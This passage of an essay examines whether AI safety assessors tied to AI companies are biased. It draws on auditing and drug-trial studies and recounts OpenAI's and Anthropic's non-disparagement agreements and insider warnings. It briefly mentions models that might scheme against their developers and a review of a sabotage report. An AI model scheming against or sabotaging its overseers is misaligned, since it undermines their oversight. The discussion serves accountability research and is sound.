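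The difference is modest, and the sample (130 people, after nine withdrew their answers) was barely large enough to detect it. If the imagined client had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this wide about 4% of the time. The auditors' answers about what the right accounting would be also leaned the same way, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment might also understate the influence of real clients, because its clients were imaginary and the auditors could not lose them. The auditors had good reason to be on their guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

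### People hired to take a side

Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments with members of the public, 112 in each, to find out whether people believe their own biased judgements. They put people in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller who each had an agent, and gave all four the same information about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and the seller each said what they thought the company was worth. Their agents endorsed or revised these figures, and the two sides negotiated a price.

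Each agent also gave the experimenters a private estimate that neither buyer nor seller would see. The experimenters asked the agents to be impartial and paid an extra $3 to any agent whose estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had put on the company. Agents who had only been flattering their clients therefore had good reason to stop, but the private estimates still favoured the clients.

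| Private estimates (averages, in millions of dollars) | Experiment that varied pay | Experiment that varied acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| Buyers' agents | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Gap between them | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Part of the gap that agents put down to their roles | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The last row comes from asking agents how far their roles had moved their estimates. They knew they were somewhat biased, but the bias they reported equalled only about an eighth of the gap in one experiment and a third in the other. They also overestimated their accuracy. In the acquaintance experiment, 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' estimates, but only 25% were. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper, had used the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest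 compromise professionals who are often unaware of it.

The pay experiment compared agents on a fixed fee of $9, agents who shared in their client's gains, and agents whose client could reward them afterwards with up to $10 of further business. Their private estimates did not differ significantly between these groups. Agents on the fixed fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing if the client did well. In the acquaintance experiment, some agents never met their client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with the client for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The amount of contact made no significant difference either, and merely acting for someone was enough to bias an agent.

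Moore and colleagues suggest that paid partisans have an obvious excuse, since they can tell themselves they argued the case because they were paid. Someone without that excuse may resolve the discomfort by coming to believe what she argued.

But these results are weak evidence that money and friendship do no further harm. Each experiment had 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and condition, or about nine in each, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The financial incentives were also tiny. An agent who shared in her client's gains earned another 50 cents for every $1 million that the price moved in the client's favour, while an AI researcher's shares can be worth millions of dollars. And a few minutes of small talk creates a much weaker bond than a marriage or a ten-year friendship.

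### Choosing the standard that suits one's side

Experiments on lawsuits help to explain how an honest person comes to hold a biased view. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) summarises a series in which people read the file of a case where a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Half played the plaintiff and half the defendant, and they had to predict what a judge who had read the same file had awarded. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice the defendants'.

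According to lecture slides by the economist David Autor (2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*), one experiment in the series varied when people learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the file, and others found out only after reading it and writing down their predictions. The experimenters expected the first group to disagree more, because reading evidence in a biased way is easier than changing a fair estimate one has already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed their own and their co-authors' experiments and concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

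If they are right, Carlsmith can take some comfort in having formed his main views as an outsider, but his judgment of evidence he has met since could still be biased. An assessor who joins a company young, before she has worked out what she thinks, has no such protection.

People also choose the standard of fairness that suits them. In an older experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, one person had worked seven hours and received $25, and another had worked ten. People who believed they had worked the ten hours thought they deserved about $35, close to the same hourly rate. When someone else had worked the ten hours, people thought about $30 was fair. Neither figure is absurd, so people could reach the one that suited them without reasoning badly.

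An AI assessor has a similar choice. She can compare Anthropic with its competitors and call it careful, or compare it with what a prudent civilisation would accept, as Carlsmith does, and call it reckless. Both judgements are defensible. If her tie to the company influences which comparison comes to mind, a reader could check every sentence she writes without finding a mistake.

Babcock and colleagues also found a way to reduce the bias. They had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the motorcycle case, and in about half the pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. In the other pairs, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $22,000 more than defendants did. The exercise reduced that gap to under $5,000, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size, and reduced the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

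In the group's earlier research, warning people about the bias did not reduce it. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. An assessor who says she knows about the danger therefore gives readers little reason for confidence, but a detailed case against her employer may reasonably give them more. Carlsmith wrote such a case before he started at Anthropic. Nobody has shown how long the benefit of writing one lasts, and the students needed it for only half an hour.

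### Drug trials and their sponsors

In medicine, industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared the two kinds of study for drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of every 100 studies without industry sponsorship found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

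The reviewers found hardly any difference in the quality of the methods. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as carefully as other studies did, and more of them kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A reader using the standard checklist would not have spotted the bias. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. This finding is the most relevant to AI assessors because it concerns what researchers say about results they already have.

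As with the cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites, some of the difference may come from companies choosing more promising products. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence "definitive", according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), but the review rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Medical Xpress lists several ways a sponsor can affect a study, from framing the question and designing the trial to selective reporting and "spin". A scientist may do everything honestly after the question is framed and still give the sponsor the answer it wanted.

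A company's funding may influence a study more when one of its employees is an author. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Of those with at least one industry-affiliated author, 91.5% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 78.8% of those with none. This gap may overstate the effect of employment, since companies could assign their own scientists to the drugs they expect to succeed.

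An AI assessor's work is usually closer to writing a review article than to running a trial, because she weighs evidence that other people have produced. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* looked at reviews of whether artificial sweeteners affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies favoured sweeteners, compared with only one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Four sponsored reviews are far too few to measure the effect precisely. Sponsored reviews could plausibly be anywhere from about twice to more than a hundred times as likely to favour sweeteners.

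### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of the drug research assigned sponsors at random. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, came closer to doing so with auditors. The state requires heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Over two years, the researchers compared 233 factories under a new system (3ie, which helped to fund the trial, gives this figure) with 240 that stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

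1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop around.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool and nothing from the factory.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%, to roughly 6% of audits. Factories responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest factories reduced their emissions most.

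Many auditors worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports on the two groups of factories, the improvement remained, so it was not simply the result of assigning more honest auditors to the new system. The same person reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one in the same year. So although an assessor may well have the integrity that others vouch for, readers still need to know whom she is working for.

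Under the old system, the state recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. These safeguards failed because almost nobody checked the readings and the factories still chose and paid the auditors.

But much of the false reporting was probably deliberate. Factories often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors invented them. The trial is therefore good evidence of what people report when a client can dismiss them, but not of what they sincerely believe. The researchers also introduced all four changes together, so they could not separate the effect of the pooled pay from that of the surprise checks. An AI evaluator that refuses company money, as METR does, has adopted at most one of the four changes. Nobody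 repeats METR's work inside Anthropic, and Anthropic still decides whom to admit.

The Gujarat auditors responded to rewards for accuracy, but the agents in the E-Settle experiments did not. One likely reason is that an auditor who has been inventing readings can start measuring, while an agent who believes her own biased estimate sees no error to correct. Another is that the agents had already spent the session acting for a client when the experimenters asked them to be impartial, whereas auditors under the new system never worked for the factory.

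### The hope of a job or another contract

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and many charge the borrowers they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of these agencies. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged borrowers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged borrowers plausibly had more business to lose. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, staff who monitored existing ratings of complex debt were more accurate than business-side staff who issued ratings. Both groups had the same employer, so a salary alone does not explain the difference. An AI company's employee may judge its models better if she does not report to the people who want to sell them.

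An individual evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI could write a gentle report to please it or a sharp one to impress it, since a company that wants good safety researchers may prefer a candidate who found a real fault. The agents in the pay experiment who hoped for more business showed signs of both. Only 17% of them endorsed their client's figure outright, compared with about half of the other agents. Two-thirds of the changes they suggested pushed the figure further in the client's favour, but 27% advised moderation. Their private estimates appeared no more biased than anyone else's, though the experiment was too small to be sure.

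If evaluators behave in the same way, career hopes mainly affect what they say, and readers have most reason to worry about reports on faults that a company would rather keep secret. A sharp private memo would impress the company as much as a public one, without harming it.

### What people inside AI companies report about themselves

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023 for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls thinking the move meant giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He had believed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, where researchers have deeper access to the best models and can work at larger scale. He now calls this "a bad take" and says he had his "AI lab blinders on".

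Irving still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale training runs. But he argues that people who do this research every day easily come to see it as the research that matters. He blames this partly on cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink", and thinks it has confined companies' safety work to a fairly narrow set of strategies that may not be enough.

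His mistake was to misjudge which research was worth doing, not to think too highly of DeepMind, which he was leaving. A sponsor can influence a drug trial in a similar way, by choosing the research question. An assessor with the same blinders might examine every safety measure a company uses and criticise each one fairly, but never ask about measures the company had not considered.

Irving's account fits the idea that he saw more clearly once he had left DeepMind, but other explanations fit too. Outside research may have become more useful since 2023. His current view also suits his plans, because he is leaving the institute to found a nonprofit that will do independent alignment research. He was recalling a belief from more than two years earlier, and we can't know what he would think now if he had stayed at DeepMind.

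In the discussion below Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company said he thinks his social and professional surroundings distort his judgement far more than his shares do. He thought even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco has easily ten times the effect on how a person thinks about these questions. He also listed the pressures of holding a stable, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings or say something wrong, and enjoying being among those who know what is going on.

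He gave two kinds of reason for thinking that his shares have little influence on him. One was that he never notices himself thinking about their value when he argues inside Anthropic for something that would cost it money. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The E-Settle agents support that reply, since they noticed only a fraction of their own bias. The shareholder agreed that outsiders need not take his word for it.

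His other reason is that his own shares add very little to his wish for Anthropic to succeed. He has pledged half of them to charity and expects to give away most of the rest, and his colleagues hold far more shares that will go to similar causes. If Anthropic prospers, the causes he cares about will receive a great deal of money whether or not he owns any shares himself. This is a good argument that his shares matter little at the margin, and it does not depend on what he notices. It is also a reason to think that money biases him more than his personal wealth would suggest, and he accepts that donations that depend on the company's success are a source of bias.

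The experiments partly support his ranking. The E-Settle agents favoured their clients because of whom they were acting for, and varying their pay made no detectable difference. But the stakes were a few dollars, so the experiments cannot show that a fortune in shares matters less than one's friends. The two influences are also hard to separate in a company where most people own shares. If everyone an employee eats lunch with would lose money from a pause in AI development, their financial interests may shape what they find reasonable, and their views may then influence her, even if she owns no shares. The same could happen to an evaluator who refuses company pay but works in the company's office.

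### How far the findings carry over to AI

The earlier example of two assessors used invented numbers, in which the tied assessor passed 60% of bad companies and the independent one 20%. The measured effects suggest a smaller difference. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts about 1.4 times as often as the others. If a tie made an assessor 1.4 times as likely to pass a bad company, she would pass 28% of them. A listener she reassured would then be about 77% confident that a company was good, compared with 82% for the independent assessor and 61% for the tied assessor in the original example.

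Small biases can add up, though, because an assessment of an AI company usually contains many judgements. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, for example, relied on a checklist of assumptions. Suppose a reassuring conclusion requires five separate assumptions, and an unbiased assessor would accept each one half the time. She would accept all five about 3% of the time. An assessor who was 1.27 times as likely to accept each, the ratio from the drug studies, would accept all five about 10% of the time, more than three times as often, even though her bias would be hard to detect in any one judgement.

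The bias could be larger in AI assessment than it was among auditors. Moore and colleagues had to choose carefully to find problems that the accounting rules didn't settle. In AI safety, almost no important problem is settled by established rules, as Cotra pointed out when she called talk of auditing premature. The auditors also imagined their client only while answering a questionnaire, whereas an employee may work for a company for years.

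Other features of AI assessment could reduce the bias. Many AI assessors believe that they and their families may die if they get the answer wrong, which is a stronger reason to be accurate than a $3 bonus. That may not help them much, because people also avoid believing what frightens them. The field also talks about bias constantly, but warning the litigants about bias did not make them less biased.

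Hubinger's job may also bias his view of Anthropic more than his view of the danger of AI. An agent leans towards what her client wants others to believe, and Anthropic does not want the public to believe that AI is safe. Its leaders have called for a coordinated slowdown, and Hubinger can say that AI may kill everyone without contradicting his employer. The company benefits more from the belief that the world is better off with Anthropic in the race. A listener who applied the auditing research carefully would therefore discount Hubinger's views on the danger of AI very little, and his views on whether Anthropic's work reduces that danger much more.

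What people expect to find can bias them even when they have no tie to a company. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which volunteers questioned suspects about a staged theft. The experimenters told some volunteers that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. This substantially affected whom the volunteers believed guilty afterwards. Observers who heard only the recordings judged 40% of suspects guilty when the questioner had expected guilt and 30% when he had not, although this difference could more easily have arisen by chance than the effect on the questioners. An evaluator who expects a model to scheme against its developers might likewise question it in a way that makes it look guilty, and then convince readers who see only the transcript.

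### A study that could settle it

The simplest test would repeat the auditing experiment with AI experts. Researchers could give the experts real risk reports with the company's name removed, tell half that the company had hired them and half that a regulator had, and compare their verdicts. To be likely to detect an effect as small as the one among auditors, the researchers would need about 230 experts to judge five reports each. That is many times the size of METR's technical staff, so they would have to recruit well beyond the best-known assessors. The experiment would also measure only the effect of an imaginary client.

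Following real people as they join companies would be more informative. Researchers could ask safety specialists who receive job offers from frontier companies to make forecasts that can later be checked, and ask them again each year, along with people who turned similar offers down. Suppose Anthropic publishes 20 safety commitments with deadlines and meets 12. If everyone expected it to meet 11 before the offers, and those who joined expected 15 afterwards, then their years at the company had made them too favourable to it. If they expected 12, they had learned something outsiders did not know.

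The direction of the errors would matter more than their size, because insiders know more and should be more accurate even if they are biased. People who accept such jobs may also differ from people who decline them, so evaluators could draw lots among equally qualified staff for places inside a company, then compare the forecasts of those who went with the forecasts of those who stayed. Six places at Anthropic would be too few, so several evaluators would have to pool results over some years. Even then, the study could measure bias only on questions whose answers are known fairly soon. An assessor may be more biased about the chance of a catastrophe, where she gets no feedback.

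## Whether insiders can and do criticise their employers

An insider whose ties to a company have not distorted her judgement still has to say what she thinks. Until May 2024, many people who left OpenAI could not criticise it, because they had signed contracts that forbade them to do so for the rest of their lives.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Several of OpenAI's best-known safety staff resigned in May 2024, and hardly anyone who had left would say why. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, found that one reason was OpenAI's exit agreement, which banned former employees from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed.

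OpenAI could put pressure on departing staff because it paid them partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, after they had worked there for a set time. A departing employee received a letter telling her to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days if she wanted to keep her vested equity. The release contained the promise of silence, and OpenAI offered her nothing new in return for it. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, she could lose equity she had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

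OpenAI also gave some former employees very little time to decide whether to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* summarises a second report by Piper, who found two cases in which the documents expired after seven days. Most people signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him it could prevent him from selling it. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so an owner excluded from the company's organised sales might have waited years for any money.

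Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in the spring of 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. By his own account, this was most of what his family owned. OpenAI backed down after the story reached the press, and he kept the equity. But he did not know this would happen when he refused, and a reasonable person could well have signed.

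Sam Altman apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that documents leaked a few days later carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. The signatures show that the terms had reached the top of the company, but they don't prove that Altman was lying, because executives sign many papers they have not read closely.

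OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce their promise not to criticise the company. It removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, except where the promise was mutual. Former employees still had the ordinary duty to keep the company's secrets.

Some of the people under these agreements later assessed OpenAI from outside. One former employee disclosed in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they had signed the secret release and had later sold all their OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. Readers of METR's early evaluations had no way to learn that someone connected with it had promised never to disparage the company whose models it tested. The signer had not felt silenced, because they assumed no court would punish true and reasonable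 criticism, and lawyers later advised that the agreement was probably unenforceable. A more anxious person with the same contract might have kept quiet for years.

The "canaries" of the title are people who can reveal a secret agreement by what they don't say. Someone bound by such an agreement is not allowed to admit it, but someone who never signed one can say so. If a researcher asks 20 former employees whether they are free to criticise the company and 12 say yes, she has some reason to suspect that the other eight are not. The method is crude, since some of the eight may have missed the message or disliked the question.

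### Anthropic's clauses

Within weeks of the OpenAI story, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. An Anthropic employee replied that he had reread his contract and found no such terms.

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He conceded that routine use of such terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and said the company had been removing them since the start of June. He added that anyone who had signed them could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised concerns about safety.

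Anthropic's non-disparagement clauses were much less coercive than OpenAI's, because Anthropic followed the usual corporate practice of offering departing staff money it did not otherwise owe them in return for their silence. The secrecy harmed the public equally in both cases, because nobody could tell whether a former employee who said nothing bad had no criticism or had agreed not to voice it. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing the clause itself.

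OpenAI changed its contracts only after a journalist exposed them, and Anthropic says it began removing its terms about two weeks later. A smaller developer whose contracts no journalist has seen may still use similar terms.

### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. They may not protect an employee who warns that she thinks her company is about to build something catastrophic, because building it may be legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

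A California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026 bars developers from punishing covered employees for certain reports or using contracts to prevent those reports. It protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and of violations of the law itself. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally.

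California's AI law covers fewer people than its publicity suggested. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who discovers the same danger while preparing training data may not, and an outside contractor does not. Other California law still protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the state.

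To count as catastrophic, a risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. Even if the dismissal was retaliation, harm to children from a chatbot would probably not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

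The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. It is broader than California's law in most respects:

- **People:** it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their jobs.
- **Subjects:** they could report security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.
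- **Time:** they would have six years to bring a claim.
- **Rewards:** it would pay them nothing, unlike the scheme for people who report securities fraud.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think the bill is strong but might not protect two groups: employees who report breaches of state AI laws, and evaluators whom a company contracts to test its models. The second gap would matter a good deal here, because the embedded evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI may see as much wrongdoing as any employee.

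Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, tried in September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then. A member could reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but thinks divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain.

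Safety staff in California would have less protection than they have now if Congress overrode the state's frontier safety law and did not replace its whistleblower provisions. A House discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), included protection for AI whistleblowers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsors have since split it into separate bills, and that the one on frontier safety would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

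These laws do little to protect the public statements that an assessor's readers rely on. Lawmakers wrote the laws with confidential reports to an official or a superior in mind. An employee who publishes an essay calling her company reckless would mostly depend on the company's tolerance.

### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner got into trouble for a fairly mild criticism of OpenAI, even though she owned no shares in the company and was not employed there. She was a researcher at Georgetown University and an outside director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable. The paper recommended costly signals, meaning actions that would carry too great a penalty for someone who did not intend to keep the promise.

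One of the paper's case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic had delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar, and the paper treated this as a costly signal of restraint. It contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off among OpenAI's competitors.

The New York Times reported the following month that Altman had told Toner the paper was harmful while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI, and had written to colleagues that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner later accused him of lying to other directors to try to get her removed from the board. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman returned and Toner agreed to give up her seat.

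Helen Toner lost her seat on the board because the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman failed, not because of her paper. She has said that the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him when the argument over the paper began. The episode is better evidence of how Altman, as OpenAI's chief executive, reacted to public criticism from someone whose role was to oversee him.

Altman had some reason to complain. Unlike most critics, a director can raise her concerns in the boardroom, and few companies would be pleased to see a director praise a competitor in print. But Toner was also a policy researcher, and her readers had a claim to her honest view of which companies' promises to believe. If she had left OpenAI out of the comparison to avoid conflict, they would not have known that anything was missing.

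### A request to speak, and why people declined

Most insiders have said much less than Toner did. In 2025 Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau asked safety-minded employees of frontier companies to speak publicly if they privately think that the race to build superintelligence could well end in human extinction and would prefer an international ban to the present course. They wrote that these employees should do so even if they keep working for a company that is racing.

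They argue that governments will not agree to stop a race if each thinks nobody else would support stopping, so supporters have to be visible to one another. Bagiński and Buteau compared this to nuclear disarmament, during which the United States kept building warheads while making clear that it would rather both sides cut their arsenals. An engineer can likewise help her company compete while saying that she wishes someone would stop all the companies at once.

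They also wanted others in the field to praise people who join a company and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay quiet. Buteau gave a composite of several conversations with friends at AI companies. The friend in it admits that calling for a rule on every company would not be disloyal to his own, but says that the "vibes are all wrong", that he would lose face with his colleagues, and that he might be fired.

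Several employees answered the request in public. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished the companies could coordinate not to do it. Another commenter, who opposed a pause, defended Gao's right to say this and said that OpenAI and its rivals needed a culture in which staff felt free to speak up. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable went further than Gao, writing that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the status quo. He said that he often expressed such views inside Anthropic with little social penalty, though he would not expect the same at other companies.

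Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined. He did not think a ban was politically achievable, and he pointed out that insiders who do not call for one may disagree with it rather than be corrupt. He also thought that speaking out would either go unnoticed or annoy people whose cooperation he needed. He had little fear of being fired, since firing someone for such a statement would create a martyr. He worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them.

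Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt. He replied that policymakers are confused about whether the danger is real partly because company researchers sound so calm. Nanda doubted that more than 50 of the thousands of people at these companies would ever say that everyone, including themselves, should stop. Soares thought that a dozen respected people at a single company would be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say.

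Nanda also described how large companies usually handle interviews. They let an employee talk to journalists and podcasters if they trust him not to produce an embarrassing headline, and communications staff often insist on the right to edit a podcast. An employee who ignores the limits probably loses permission to give interviews, and could risk his job if he kept giving them after being told to stop. Carlsmith's terms at Anthropic are much looser, since they let him publish most of his writing without approval.

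Nanda accepts that such limits mislead people. He advised audiences to assume that anyone who represents a large company is not fully speaking their mind, and said he was sad that viewers of his recent interview might draw the wrong conclusions. This advice is honest but does not fully help people who rely on such interviews, since most viewers will never read a comment on a specialist forum. Soares thought that if keeping both the job and the interviews meant never calling the situation insane, a researcher who believed it was insane would do better to resign and say why.

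A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, although in hindsight he could often find nothing specific worth fearing. Even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was afraid of making people angry enough to dismiss him. He may have been free to criticise the company throughout, but that freedom would not have informed his readers if fear kept him quiet.

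Bagiński and Buteau underrate a drawback of their proposal. If the field respects only insiders who call for a ban, some will call for one to be liked, and listeners will have to discount those statements too. One commenter predicted this. Asking insiders only to state their real views would avoid most of the problem, though it would be hard to check whether they did.

### Warnings, calls for restraint and criticism of the employer

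Insiders have publicly warned that AI in general is dangerous, called for regulation or a slowdown that would bind every developer, and accused their own employers of behaving badly. These statements differ in how much they threaten the employer. Outsiders could learn about the general danger from university scientists, but they often depend on insiders for evidence about a particular company's conduct.

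| Date | Who spoke | Position at the time | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Toner | Serving director of OpenAI | Criticism of OpenAI's conduct |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Had just left OpenAI | Criticism of OpenAI's conduct |
| June 2024 | Signers of *A Right to Warn* | Mostly former staff; serving OpenAI staff signed anonymously | Criticism of companies' secrecy |
| 2025 | Gao and others, replying to Bagiński and Buteau | Serving staff | Call for restraint by all companies |
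| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Leaving Anthropic | General warning |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | Leaving OpenAI | Criticism of OpenAI's conduct |
| July 2026 | More than 1,300 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* | Staff of frontier companies | Call for means to slow development |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Leaving Anthropic | Warning, and criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Hubinger and Marks | Serving staff of Anthropic | Warning, and an admission that Anthropic has no plan yet |

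Leike led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems. When he left, he wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time (Windows Central covered the departures). He held this criticism well before the public heard it, so anyone who took his staying in the post as a sign that all was well would have been mistaken.

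*Right to Warn* asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who go public after those routes have failed. Eleven of the 13 signers had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there all signed anonymously. They may have been wrong about the risk to their careers, but they evidently had a criticism they did not want to put their names to.

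Nanda signed the letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind. He said he supported the principle but had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employers. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, was much blunter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes his remark to The New York Times that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing" to be first to artificial general intelligence. This difference fits the pattern in the table, although the two men may also have had very different things to complain about.

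Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter in which he said that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and several other crises at once. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, both in himself and at the company, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not say what Anthropic had done, so a donor would have learned very little from the letter about whether the company's safeguards were any good.

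Hitzig, by contrast, resigned from OpenAI over a particular decision, to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, and that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knew how to prevent. Because the advertisements were public, readers could judge her argument, and she did not need to reveal a secret to make it. This may be one reason why people who leave criticise products more readily than internal safety work.

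### The July letter and the September resignation

By the summer of 2026, an employee no longer needed courage to call for restraint. In July, more than 1,300 people across the frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Companies also endorsed the letter.

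That number is far above the 50 that Nanda had thought was the limit, but he was talking about a much more radical statement. The signers wanted the means to slow development, and even someone who expects never to need them could comfortably sign. The letter is good evidence that many insiders worry about the pace of development, but it is little evidence of whether they are free to criticise their employers, because employees need no protection to sign a statement their employer agrees with.

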